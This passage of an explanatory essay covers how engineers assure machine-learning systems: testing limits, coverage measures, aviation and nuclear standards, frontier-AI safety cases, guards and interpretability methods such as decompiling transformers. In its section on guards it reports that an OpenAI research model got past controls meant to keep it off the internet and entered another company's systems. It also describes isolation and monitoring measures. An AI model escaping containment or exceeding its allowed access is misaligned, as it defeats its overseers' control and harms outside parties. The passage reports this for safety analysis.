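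Petricek's point about verifying networks applies to correctness. Engineers can use static analysis, which examines code without running it, to prove that the network's arithmetic has no run-time errors, but not that the weights detect people. In conventional development, *traceability* links each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to its requirement, so reviewers can check one link at a time. Adelard explains that a learned component lacks these links. Nobody can point to the weights responsible for recognising people in dim light, so the main evidence has to come from testing the whole network.

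This also makes mistakes harder to define. Safety engineers distinguish a *failure*, in which a system departs from its expected behaviour, from the *fault* that caused it, such as a wrong line of code. When the network misses a person, the failure is clear, but there may be no particular weight that is wrong. Adelard considers the idea of a fault inside an AI component open to dispute. An image may produce the same error every time, but nobody can describe all the images that cause errors, so Adelard finds it more practical to treat the failures as random.

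Innocuity is hardest to show for large general-purpose models. A conventional program might include a whole mathematics library for the sake of a few trigonometric functions, but an engineer can list the other functions and check whether anything uses them. A language model installed to summarise maintenance reports can also write software, imitate a colleague and follow instructions hidden in a report, and nobody has a complete list of its abilities. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, point out that a model's capabilities can cause harm even when it does exactly what a user asked, for example when it helps an attacker find weaknesses in a computer system.

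### Why testing is not enough

No feasible amount of testing would be enough for the most critical systems. Aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that none is expected in the entire service life of all aircraft of one type. A modern type makes between 100 million and a billion flights, averaging about 90 minutes each. From these figures, Bloomfield and Rushby derive a limit of about one catastrophic failure per billion hours.

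Suppose engineers know only that a system has run for n hours without failing. The best they can predict is roughly an even chance that it will run for another n. A simple model gives the same answer. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible at the start, the probability of m more hours without a failure is

n / (n + m).

This is one half when m = n, so an even chance of surviving a billion hours requires a billion hours of testing, or about 115,000 years. Running a thousand copies at once would still take more than a century. After a more realistic 100,000 hours of testing, the probability of surviving the next billion hours is about 1 in 10,000.

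Driverless cars face a similar problem. The United States has a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles. Cars ten times safer would have about one per billion miles, or one every 33 million hours at 30 miles per hour. Even that may not satisfy the public. Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, said it would be a disaster if driverless cars caused 320 deaths a year in Germany, a tenth of the present total. Bloomfield and Rushby think the target might have to be 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers, which is close to or beyond the standard for aircraft.

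Testing can support more modest claims, such as one failure in a thousand uses, but only if the tests are a random sample of the situations the system will face and someone can judge every result correctly. These conditions are hard to meet even for a warehouse camera. For a language model, they also require predicting what people will ask it, including people trying to make it misbehave.

### Confidence in the design

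The arithmetic is this discouraging because it starts from complete ignorance. Aircraft engineers already have good reason to think their software has no dangerous faults, because they have traced its requirements and examined its code. *Conservative Bayesian inference* combines this prior confidence with test results. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if engineers are 95% confident that a system has no faults, n hours without a failure make another 10n failure-free hours likely.

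A short calculation shows where this improvement comes from. Let p be the engineers' confidence, before testing, that the system has no faults, and let λ be its hourly failure rate if it does have some. After n hours without a failure, the probability of 10n more is

(p + (1 − p)e^(−11λn)) / (p + (1 − p)e^(−λn)).

Nobody knows λ, so the conservative choice is whatever value makes the result lowest.

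| Confidence in no faults before testing | Lowest probability of 10n more hours without failure |
|---|---|
| 95% | 96% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 0% | 0% |

The result is only a little higher than the confidence the engineers started with, so most of the assurance comes from their knowledge of the design. For conventional code, they can justify a high value of p by explaining why each part works. They can't yet do this for a large network, and they often have direct evidence that p is zero. The most accurate image classifiers described in the previous section were wrong on about 14% of ordinary photographs. Nobody can be 95% confident that such a network has no faults, however long it runs without a serious accident.

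Engineers can reduce the testing further through *bootstrapping*. A new system has few copies in its first year, so they might need confidence for only 100,000 hours of operation. With strong confidence in the design, 10,000 hours of testing could be enough, or about six weeks with ten copies. Each year's experience then supports a larger claim for the next. Philip Koopman, who works on the safety of driverless cars, criticises this approach when it relies only on tests and accumulated experience, but accepts it when there is justified confidence beforehand. He notes that bootstrapping exposes the earliest users to more risk. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that this is acceptable if the initial risk is already tolerable.

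Bootstrapping also assumes that the future will resemble the past. If a developer replaces the model after six months, the old model's failure-free hours are weaker evidence about the new one. A model's past hours are also weaker evidence when users start giving it different work.

### Measuring how much a test covers

Programmers judge tests partly by their *structural coverage*, the proportion of the code that the tests run. Statement coverage measures how many lines ran, and branch coverage measures whether each `if` went both ways. If tests based on the requirements never reach some piece of code, either a test is missing or the code has no requirement behind it, so measuring coverage also helps programmers look for unwanted code.

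A tester learns almost nothing about a network from statement coverage. In an ordinary dense network, a single input runs every line, because the code does the same multiplications and additions for all inputs. Testing the four-line program for the larger of two numbers on one input, such as (7, 2), gives 100% statement coverage, although h3 is zero in that test and could be badly wrong.

The nearest thing to a branch is a ReLU unit, which is either on or off. Three units can have up to 2³ = 8 on-off patterns, but only four are possible in this network, apart from ties and zeros, because h2 is on when b is positive and h3 is on when b is negative. The three inputs tested in the first section cover three of these patterns. The fourth, with h1 and h3 on, occurs for inputs such as (−1, −4). Within each pattern the network is a linear formula, so a few well-chosen tests would determine its behaviour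 there. Covering every pattern of a tiny network this way comes close to a proof.

A network with n units can have up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns. At a billion tests a second, covering the patterns of 100 units could take 40 trillion years. Conventional programs have the same problem, since 100 independent `if` statements also allow 2¹⁰⁰ paths. For the most critical aircraft software, engineers instead show that each condition can affect its decision on its own, which usually takes only a few more tests than there are conditions. They can accept this because they have also read the code and know what each condition is for, whereas a network's units come with no such explanation.

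In *DeepXplore* (2017), Kexin Pei and colleagues proposed measuring *neuron coverage*, the share of units whose activation exceeds a threshold on at least one test. The number of items to cover grows with the number of units instead of the number of patterns. Neuron coverage can expose some omissions, such as the failure of (3, 5) and (7, 2) to switch on unit h3. Pei and colleagues searched for inputs that activated new units and made several networks disagree. They found thousands of errors, including images on which a self-driving system would steer into a guard rail.

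But tests with full neuron coverage can miss a serious mistake. Suppose the third line of the program is `relu(-a/4)` instead of `relu(-b)`. Between them, the inputs (7, 2) and (−4, −1) switch on all three units, and the network still gives the right answers, 7 and −1. For (−1, −4), however, it returns 2.75 instead of −1. The two tests miss this error because neither switches on the same combination of units.

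Later studies found that coverage was a poor measure of test quality. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), Zenan Li and colleagues found no strong correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of errors it revealed on natural inputs. They suspected that earlier successes came from the search for adversarial inputs, not from the coverage. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues found that tests generated to increase neuron coverage found fewer defects and looked less natural.

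Newer measures are based on activations taken together. *Surprise adequacy*, which Jinhan Kim, Robert Feldt and Shin Yoo proposed in 2019, measures how far a test's activations are from those on the training data. A 2023 criterion by Yuanyuan Yuan and colleagues tracks how the units in a layer vary together. These can help a tester choose more varied inputs, but they don't provide a way to calculate a failure rate from a set of tests. The underlying difficulty, as Adelard explains, is that a network's output can change so irregularly that success on two similar inputs doesn't guarantee success on one between them.

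### What standards and regulators ask for

Most safety standards assume that engineers can trace requirements into a design. In *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), the Institution of Engineering and Technology accepts that AI leaves a gap in this tracing and that developers will need alternative safety arguments to fill it. It offers ten "pillars of assurance" for such an argument, including hazard analysis, data and human factors. The guidance supplements existing standards, and following it does not guarantee compliance with the law.

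In the British nuclear industry, engineers must justify a computer-based system by demonstrating excellence in how they produced it and then obtaining an independent assessment of the finished system. Adelard expects both requirements to apply to AI but finds problems with each. Good practice in training networks changes quickly, and following it gives less assurance than usual because each stage of development can't reliably detect faults from the previous one. The independent assessment often has to treat the network as a black box, so the limits of testing apply again. Adelard's final report, dated March 2026, contains advice and research proposals, not binding rules. In it, Adelard recommends analysing the whole system first, including its operators, and assumes that the network stops learning before it enters service.

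In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed *learning assurance* as a substitute for conventional design assurance. Developers must show that their data cover the intended conditions of use, control and record the training process, and test whether the trained network generalises and tolerates disturbances. They then check that the version installed on the aircraft behaves like the one they trained. These steps restore a documented chain from requirements to the installed network, but they don't explain the weights. EASA published the second issue of its guidance in 2024 and opened a consultation on general specifications for AI in November 2025. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), the agency was moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation by September 2026.

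SAE and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for the aviation industry, have a joint committee working on a process standard for AI (ARP6983/ED-324), which was still a draft in early 2025. ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on AI safety in road vehicles, in December 2024. It is a "publicly available specification", a step short of a full international standard. It calls for developers to use evidence from an AI component's whole life, including its data and its performance on the road, to argue that the component is safe.

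### Safety cases for frontier models

A safety case can be useful even without a detailed standard, because the developer has to explain what evidence would be sufficient. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most advanced models use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to a given deployment context, which is hard to specify for a model that people will use in thousands of contexts.

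In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* applied the idea of a safety case to training itself. OpenAI wrote that any frontier reinforcement learning run should require structured safety documents to continue. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into effect internally, according to 卜's report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

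The guidelines place some strong checks on the people who make the argument. Someone from another team must write a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses, and the training team must answer it. Any one of the senior reviewers, who include the chief scientist and the heads of research and safety, can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alarm in time, training stops automatically. These rules should make a weak argument harder to approve, but they can't supply missing evidence about how a model will behave.

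OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed in November. It divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. As 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) explains, a safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence isn't good enough. During research, OpenAI doesn't yet trust alignment (training that makes a model behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm on its own, so it relies on isolation and monitoring, including a central control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds.

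This is a considerable change from 2024, when Bloomfield and Rushby examined company and national safety frameworks and found only weak forms of assurance, such as attempts to provoke bad behaviour. They compared the main remedy, adjusting the model, to a fox guarding a henhouse. One exception was Guaranteed Safe AI, a research proposal that seeks mathematical guarantees, but by their count it covered only three of the eight steps in conventional safety engineering.

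### Guard the network or assure it

Bloomfield and Rushby would rather place little trust in the network and surround it with simpler parts that engineers can assure. On the warehouse truck, a *guard* might consist of a laser scanner and a short conventional program that applies the brakes when anything is within 8 metres. It would sometimes stop the truck for a pallet, but it would not need to recognise people.

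A guard can greatly reduce the testing required for the network. Suppose the truck may hit somebody at most once in a billion hours. If the guard fails once in every 10,000 times it is needed, the network can make a dangerous mistake once in 100,000 hours. A hundred trucks could collect that many hours of testing in about six weeks. Engineers still need strong evidence that the guard works, but its program is short enough for them to read.

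The calculation assumes that the network and the guard fail independently. Suppose instead that 1% of the network's dangerous mistakes happen in thick dust, which also blinds the scanner. The truck would then hit somebody about once in 10 million hours, a hundred times too often. Engineers therefore prefer guards that work differently from the system they monitor, and often use several layers.

A car on a public road can't stop for every object, so its guard needs to recognise other vehicles and predict where they will go, which usually requires machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving such a guard a simpler guard of its own, and repeating this until the last guard is conventional software. Some work by language models is easy to check with ordinary software. For example, a short program can confirm that a delivery schedule never sends one truck to two places at once. But for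 advice, research or open-ended office work, people often can't specify a correct answer in advance, and the only available checker may be another language model with similar weaknesses.

Guards also face a new difficulty when the system they contain can plan. An AI agent may find a way around a restriction while pursuing its task, whereas the detector on the truck cannot look for gaps in the scanner's coverage. In July 2026, an OpenAI research model got past controls meant to keep it off the internet and entered another company's systems. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI concluded isolation alone could not contain a highly capable model. The company added further layers of isolation and now uses its strongest models to look for ways through them.

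Those who want assurance of the network itself can therefore argue that guards don't remove the need for it. They seek this assurance through careful training, automated examination of the model and protections inside it. OpenAI's plan relies more on alignment once a model leaves its isolated environment, because staff and customers need the model to reach files, tools and the internet. Bloomfield and Rushby respond that aligning an opaque model is intractable, and that engineers should concentrate on using AI safely within a larger system.

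They are clearly right about the truck, since a simple guard can prevent the main harm. Their case is weaker for a general-purpose agent, whose harms are harder to define and whose guards may themselves be language models. They accept that practical systems vary in how much the safety case relies on the network's own behaviour. Even modest reliance requires evidence about when the network fails. In the warehouse, engineers who knew which visual cues the detector uses could predict whether dust would make it fail at the same moments as the scanner, rather than learning this from accidents or a lucky choice of tests.

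## Can a small trained network be turned back into readable code?

To know which visual cues a detector relies on, engineers would have to work out what its weights do. The most complete way would be *decompilation*, which in ordinary software means recovering readable source code from a binary. For a network, it means finding short, readable code that behaves the same way as the weights. Researchers have had the most success with small transformers trained on tasks such as sorting a list or copying a string. Programmers already know how to write programs for these tasks, so they can tell whether the recovered code makes sense.

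### A programming language built like a transformer

Transformers are awkward to decompile into Python, because Python programs depend on loops and branches that a transformer doesn't have. In 2021 Gail Weiss and colleagues designed RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language, whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. `select` specifies which input positions each position reads from, as an attention head does when it assigns proportions. `aggregate` averages the values at those positions, as the head does when it blends information. An *elementwise operation* applies the same function separately at each position, as an MLP does.

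Three lines are enough to find the most frequent character in a string. In a 2026 dialect called D-RASP, they look like this:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
scores = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(scores)
```

The variable `token` holds a list for each position, with one slot for every character in the alphabet. The slot for the character at that position contains 1 and the others contain 0. The empty list in `s=[]` means that no selector favours any position, so the first line averages the lists for all the characters read so far. This gives each character's share of the string. The second line uses each share as the score for that character, and the third turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order. On the string "banana", the shares develop like this:

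| Read so far | Share of a | Share of b | Share of n | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0 | 1 | 0 | b |
| ba | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | a and b tie |
| ban | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | all tie |
| bana | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | a |
| banan | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | a and n tie |
| banana | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.33 | a |

The program ranks the characters by their shares of the string, without counting them. This gives the same order as counts would, so the program works on a string of any length.

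Copying a string needs `select`, and the program that does it is an induction head written as code. One selector looks up the character before each position, and a second finds the position where that character matches the one the network has just written. When the network is copying "cat" and has just written "c", the second selector finds the "a" in the original string.

### From code to weights

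Turning a program into weights is easier than the reverse. Tracr, a compiler that David Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, turns RASP programs into transformers. Researchers can test their methods on these networks because they already know which program each one implements. For the same reason, Sun and Toneva wrote their six permutation checkers in RASP and made 100 variants of each.

Several teams have recovered RASP programs from weights that the Tracr compiler produced. However, a compiler can give each variable its own separate part of the vector, and nothing in ordinary training makes a network do this.

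Another approach is to change the training. In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Dan Friedman, Alexander Wettig and Danqi Chen trained a modified transformer that stores discrete values and makes discrete attention choices, so that people can convert the trained weights into code. Developers have to choose this restricted design from the start, so it doesn't help with networks already trained in the usual way.

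### Decompiling an ordinary transformer

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, 2026) decompiled small GPT-2-style transformers that they had trained by standard methods. They first translated the weights into a very long D-RASP program that computes exactly the same thing as the transformer, then shortened it.

The translation works because the residual stream is a sum. Before the first layer, each position's vector is the sum of a part that represents the token and a part that represents the position. When an attention head compares two positions, the comparison splits into four parts: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each part is a table. An entry in the token-token table might show how strongly a 7 attends to a 9, which a person can understand without knowing the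 hundreds of numbers in the network's vectors. Later layers can be split in the same way.

The `norm` function is an obstacle because it divides each vector by its spread, which depends on all the vector's parts at once. Huang and colleagues replace this varying divisor with a constant and prove that the translation is exact if doing so does not change the network's outputs. In practice, the replacement usually had little effect on the outputs of networks that handled inputs longer than those in training.

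The exact program becomes far too long to read as layers are added. Each head creates a new version of every variable it receives, so a first layer with four heads turns the two starting variables into 11: the original two, two from each head and one from the MLP. For the most-frequent-character task, the translation of a one-layer network with four heads had 56 lines, while the translation with four layers had 16,201,616.

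To shorten it, Huang and colleagues attach an adjustable gate to each connection. They train the gates to close as many connections as possible while keeping the predictions similar to the original network's, and replace each closed connection with a constant. They do this in stages, so they never have to write out all 16 million lines. For the most frequent character, this reduced both networks to three lines.

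The remaining tables and functions may still be hard to interpret, so the researchers try to replace them with *primitives*, simple operations from a prepared library. One primitive for `select` picks positions with the same token, and another picks the position one step back. An elementwise primitive called "harden" sets the largest entry in a list to 1 and the rest to 0. When no primitive fits an MLP, a person has to work out the function from examples of its inputs and outputs.

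A decompilation succeeds if the program gives the same answer as the network on at least 90% of test inputs. If the answer has several tokens, they must all match. Among the programs that pass, the researchers choose the shortest.

### Which networks gave up their programs

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 51 to 150. Staying correct on inputs longer than any seen in training is called *length generalisation*. Some tasks were algorithms, such as sorting. Others used *formal languages*, sets of strings defined by a rule, and the network had to list the symbols that could come next.

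| Type of task | Decompiled, if the network generalised to longer inputs | Decompiled, if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 8 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| Formal languages | 9 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

The pipeline automatically recovered the copying method described above and expressed it entirely in primitives. For sorting, each number attends most to the smallest number larger than itself, so the network can write 4, 9, 10 and 15 in order by finding each one's successor.

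The program recovered for nested brackets is more surprising because it averages over the whole string, including the marker that starts it, instead of keeping the obvious running count. The task allows up to four brackets to be open at once. After "(()", the shares are 1/4 for the start marker, 2/4 for opening brackets and 1/4 for closing ones. Since there is always exactly one start marker, its share represents one bracket. The share of opening brackets exceeds that of closing ones by 1/4, so one bracket is still open. After "((((", the difference is 4/5 and the start marker's share is 1/5, so four brackets are open and the program forbids a fifth.

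Someone who reads this program can predict that the network will probably start to make mistakes at some string length, even if it made none in tests with 150 symbols. In a string of 1,000 brackets, one unclosed bracket changes the difference between the shares by only about 0.001, and the network has to distinguish even smaller amounts in longer strings. Engineers want this kind of prediction from reading code.

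Huang and colleagues regard the failed decompilations as a finding about transformers. Earlier work had conjectured that a transformer generalises to longer inputs on tasks that a short RASP program can solve. If so, a network that fails on longer inputs probably contains no such program to recover. The results fit this well, but the method also failed on five formal languages where the network did generalise. For brackets nested up to three deep, it failed because the replacement for `norm` did not work. A failed decompilation therefore doesn't prove that a network lacks a short program. The success rates also describe favourable cases, because the researchers kept the network that generalised best on each task.

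The 90% criterion is loose by the standards of software assurance. A program that passes it could be wrong on one input in ten, and pruning tends to remove whatever matters only on rare inputs. For example, if only 5% of the test inputs had a negative b, a decompiler could delete h3 from the maximum network and still report a match of 95%.

### Small networks that resist explanation

Even very small networks can be hard to explain fully. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for mathematical ways to explain networks, released a set of test cases called *AlgZoo*. It contains networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, all trained on simple algorithmic tasks. ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These networks read one number at a time and apply the same weights at each step.

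| Weights | Length of list | Accuracy | ARC's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | full |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | more or less full |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | partial |

The smallest network is nearly the same as one that ARC built by hand. It has two units, p and q, which start at zero. For each new number x, they become

```
p, q = relu(q - p + x), relu(p - q - x)
```

and at the end the scores for the two positions are p − q and q − p. On the list (3, 5), the units hold (3, 0) after the first number and (2, 0) after the second. The scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position. In effect, it subtracts one number from the other and checks the sign.

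The trained network does almost the same, but in some regions it weights the two numbers slightly differently. From the size of this mismatch, about one part in 2,048, ARC calculated that the network should make one error in about 13,000 lists, which is very close to the error rate it measured. ARC thinks an explanation should make this kind of calculation possible, so that someone can work out how accurate the network is from its weights, without testing it on examples. ARC also counts how many bits of information the explanation takes from the weights, about 40 in this case. For a full understanding, the explanation should take no more information from the weights than training put into them.

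ARC found part of the program in the network with 432 weights. One of its 16 units roughly stores the largest number before the latest one, and another stores how much the latest number raised that maximum. Both follow from the identity behind the maximum network, ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b. Three more units hold related quantities, such as the largest number excluding one particular entry. Using this idea, ARC built a network by hand that is 99% accurate. But most of the other 11 units have dense connections, and ARC could not match them to anything in the hand-built version. ARC also could not estimate the trained network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as by testing it.

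Huang and colleagues reduced a four-layer transformer to three lines, while ARC could not explain 16 units, but they used very different standards. A correct program for finding the second-largest number would agree with ARC's network on at least 95.3% of lists, because that is how often the network is right. It would pass a 90% test of matching outputs even if it worked nothing like the network. The programs of Huang and colleagues are better evidence than matching outputs alone, since they come from pruning the network's own computation. But a program can match most of a network's outputs and still explain little about its errors, which are what ARC wanted to explain.

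ARC no longer assumes that an explanation must be readable. In May 2026, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* described a way to estimate a network's average output without running it on any input. The method passes an approximate distribution of activations through the layers. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of testing on random inputs while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It could also sometimes estimate the probability of events 100 times too rare for testing to measure, for which an average loss is uninformative.

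However, these networks had random weights, which the method depends on. ARC expects trained networks to be much harder. The accompanying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), conjectures that analysing the weights can match any other way of estimating a network's behaviour, given information about how it was trained. If this is true, someone could estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play, although the analysis might never produce code a person can follow.

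### Swapping values between runs

Two programs can give the same output on every input and still work differently, so matching outputs are not enough to confirm a reading of a network. Here are two programs for the larger of a and b:

```
gap = max(a - b, 0)
out = b + gap
```

```
a_is_larger = a > b
out = a if a_is_larger else b
```

Researchers can distinguish them with an *interchange intervention*. They run the network on one input, save an internal value, and insert it into a run on another input. They then check whether the output changes as it should if the network implements the proposed program.

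In the maximum network, h1 is 5 on the input (7, 2) and 0 on (3, 5). If we run the network on (3, 5) but set h1 to 5, the output is 5 + 5 − 0 = 10. In the first program, `gap` is 5 on (7, 2), and using that value in the run on (3, 5) also gives 5 + 5 = 10. In the second program, `a_is_larger` is true on (7, 2), and using that value in the run on (3, 5) gives 3. So h1 behaves like `gap` rather than `a_is_larger`. Ordinary tests could not have shown this, because both programs always return the correct maximum.

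The general theory behind this test is *causal abstraction*. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses it to define when a network implements a program. In one version of the definition, each variable in the program corresponds to its own group of units, and a mapping translates that group's activations into the variable's value. The network implements the program if changing a group of units and then translating the result always gives the same answer as translating first and changing the corresponding variable.

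A variable may need more than one unit to represent it. In one example, two units compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If the first is 0, x₁ could be equal to x₂ or smaller. The two units are equal only when x₁ and x₂ are equal, so together they represent the variable "x₁ equals x₂".

Researchers can't try every swap in larger networks, so they sample pairs of inputs and report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the proportion of swaps after which the network gives the output the program would give.

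### The same program with different weights

Some differences between networks don't matter to a reader. Suppose we multiply both weights that feed h1 in the maximum network by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10:

max(a, b) = 0.1 × ReLU(10a − 10b) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b).

The network still computes the same function, because the ReLU of ten times a number is ten times its ReLU. On (7, 2), h1 is now 50 instead of 5. Swapping that value into the run on (3, 5) still gives 0.1 × 50 + 5 = 10, so the network passes the same test and implements the same program. Only the variable's units have changed, as if from centimetres to millimetres. Any positive factor would work, so infinitely many sets of weights share this program. ARC uses this to rescale its small networks into a standard form before trying to read them.

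### Many readings of one network

A more serious problem arises when one set of weights fits several programs. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for this in a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler steps. For example:

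- (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)
- (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

These programs compute different intermediate values. When both inputs are 1, `a OR b` and `a AND b` in the first program are both true, while both bracketed steps in the second are false.

The researchers first looked for circuits by removing every possible combination of units and connections, and found 85 smaller networks that still computed XOR perfectly. They could interpret each of these as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways on average, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. They then started from two candidate programs and looked for places in the network where swapping in values from another input always produced the output the program predicted. They found 159 such places, including some for each program. Most of these explanations contradict each other about which steps the network performs or where it performs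 them.

The problem grew with network size. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had just one explanation. A larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

These tasks make it unusually easy for a wrong explanation to pass. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so an explanation needs to fit only four cases and the swaps between them. A program for sorting lists has to fit many more cases. Méloux and colleagues found some support for this when they trained one network to compute several logic gates at once. The number of explanations fell as they went from one gate to four, but not significantly after that. They accept that large language models might not have the same problem, but argue that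 anyone who believes this should explain why it would disappear.

Decompilation can also give different programs for the same task. Huang and colleagues found that training with different random numbers, or pruning with a different preference for short programs, can change the recovered program, though the programs were often similar. They recovered two programs for copying strings in which no pair of neighbouring characters repeats: one stores triples of characters, and the other uses only selection and averaging.

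### When the mapping does the work

All these tests depend on how researchers translate activations into the program's variables. If a variable is spread over many units, they need a more flexible mapping. The most common method, *distributed alignment search*, trains a rotation of the activations so that particular coordinates behave like the variables. Unlike a rotation, which can only recombine directions, a more complicated mapping can do calculations of its own.

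In the maximum network, for example, the second program failed because it required an output of 3 where the network gave 10. No mapping at that layer could have made it match the network, because the activations are (0, 5, 0) for both inputs (3, 5) and (4, 5), so the layer no longer contains the value of a.

We can add a fourth unit that stores a for positive inputs but has no effect on the output. The hidden layer then contains enough information to recover both inputs, so a researcher can translate its activations into the variables a, b and `a_is_larger`. In an ordinary run, `a_is_larger` is never true when a is 3 and b is 5, so the researcher can assign any unused activations to that combination, including some that make the network output 3. With this mapping, the second program passes the test, although the network still works by adding a gap to b.

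Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this problem is general. If researchers allow any reversible mapping between the network and the algorithm, then under fairly mild conditions every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it. The conditions are that each layer keeps enough information to tell the inputs apart and can produce every possible output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

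The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, but their experiments also included networks that couldn't. They used Pythia language models and sentences like the one where John gives a drink to Mary. With a flexible mapping, an algorithm for choosing the right name reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy in models with random weights. These models had learned nothing, so the accuracy must have come from the mapping. In a smaller network, rotations found an algorithm's variables in the early layers but not in the third, while flexible mappings could find them in every layer. Success with a flexible mapping is therefore weak evidence about where a network does something, or whether it does it at all.

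Philosophers have had a similar argument about brains and other physical systems. According to Geiger and colleagues, early accounts held that a system carries out a computation if its states can be mapped to the computation's states so that the transitions match. Critics replied that such mappings are too easy to find, and many philosophers concluded that the definition had to be stricter.

### Which mappings to allow

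The simplest reply is to permit only rotations or other linear mappings. When Sutter and colleagues did this, the accuracy of the algorithm in a Pythia model rose during training, roughly along with the model's own ability to do the task, as one would expect if the mapping is finding something real. But a network may represent some features non-linearly, and researchers would then miss them. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma and recommend deciding case by case.

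Linear mappings are not completely safe either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) consider a false rule of English in which the subject's gender decides whether the verb is singular or plural, so "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". A language model might have one direction that encodes the subject's gender and an unrelated one that controls the verb.

Suppose a sentence about a man has the values (−3, −1) along the two directions, and a sentence about a woman has (3, −1). A negative second value leads the model to write "is". The diagonal between the directions mixes both. If researchers replace the man sentence's component along the diagonal with the woman sentence's, its values become (0, 2). The positive second value leads the model to write "are", which makes it look as if gender controls the verb.

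An ordinary run reveals the mistake here, because the model writes "the woman is". A false reading that fits all the ordinary outputs would be harder to notice. The researchers found such spurious features with linear mappings in real language models, in grammar tasks and in two-digit addition. They conclude that a program must pass the swapping test to be a faithful account of a network, but that passing isn't enough.

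A second safeguard is to test the mapping on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible mapping on sentences with one set of names and tested it on another set, its accuracy was low. It had apparently memorised how to handle particular names, whereas a mapping that captures a real variable should also work for new names. Geiger and colleagues also argue that looking at generalisation and prediction is the best way to settle questions about which mappings to permit. This test is useful but not decisive, because flexible mappings in the earlier experiments worked on new sentences with familiar names.

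Researchers can also choose the coordinates before they look for a program. Huang and colleagues express variables in terms of tokens and positions, which gives the decompiler much less freedom to invent a variable. They still replace some MLPs with newly fitted functions, and the pruned program is only approximately faithful. But the exact translation they start from contains no learned mapping that could perform the computation in place of the network.

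None of these rules guarantees a unique reading, and Méloux and colleagues ask whether one is necessary. Physicists can describe the same motion with two formulations of mechanics that make identical predictions. Likewise, two readings of a network may both be good enough if they predict its behaviour and help people control it. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, choosing the simplest reading did not single out one explanation. They suggest stricter criteria that would require researchers to account for the parts of the network that an explanation leaves out, and to check the explanation in several ways.

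For safety, it matters whether two readings of a network also agree outside the tests. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that exact agreement between a program and a network under corresponding interventions does not necessarily show where in the network each variable is. This may not matter to someone who only wants to predict outputs. But an engineer who wants to fix a fault by changing one variable needs to know where that variable is, because a change in the wrong place could leave the fault unfixed or damage something else.

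## Can a large language model be read as code?

Variables are much harder to find in a large language model than in the small transformers researchers have decompiled, where tokens and positions were natural variables to start from. Olah argues that finding the variables is the central task in reading any network. A running program's memory is one long row of bits, and a reverse engineer must divide it into pieces with separate meanings before any instruction makes sense. Olah expects a program written as one giant function to be hard to understand, but he calls the idea of a program whose memory has no coherent variables "terrifying".

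Ordinary binaries tend to keep each item in its own bytes, which is efficient because processors work on whole bytes. Olah suggests that activation functions have a similar effect. ReLU acts on each unit separately, which makes it useful for a network to keep a feature in one unit. If every feature had its own neuron, a reader could label the neurons and read each weight as a connection between two labels. But many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) gives the best-known example, a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

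### Three features in two numbers

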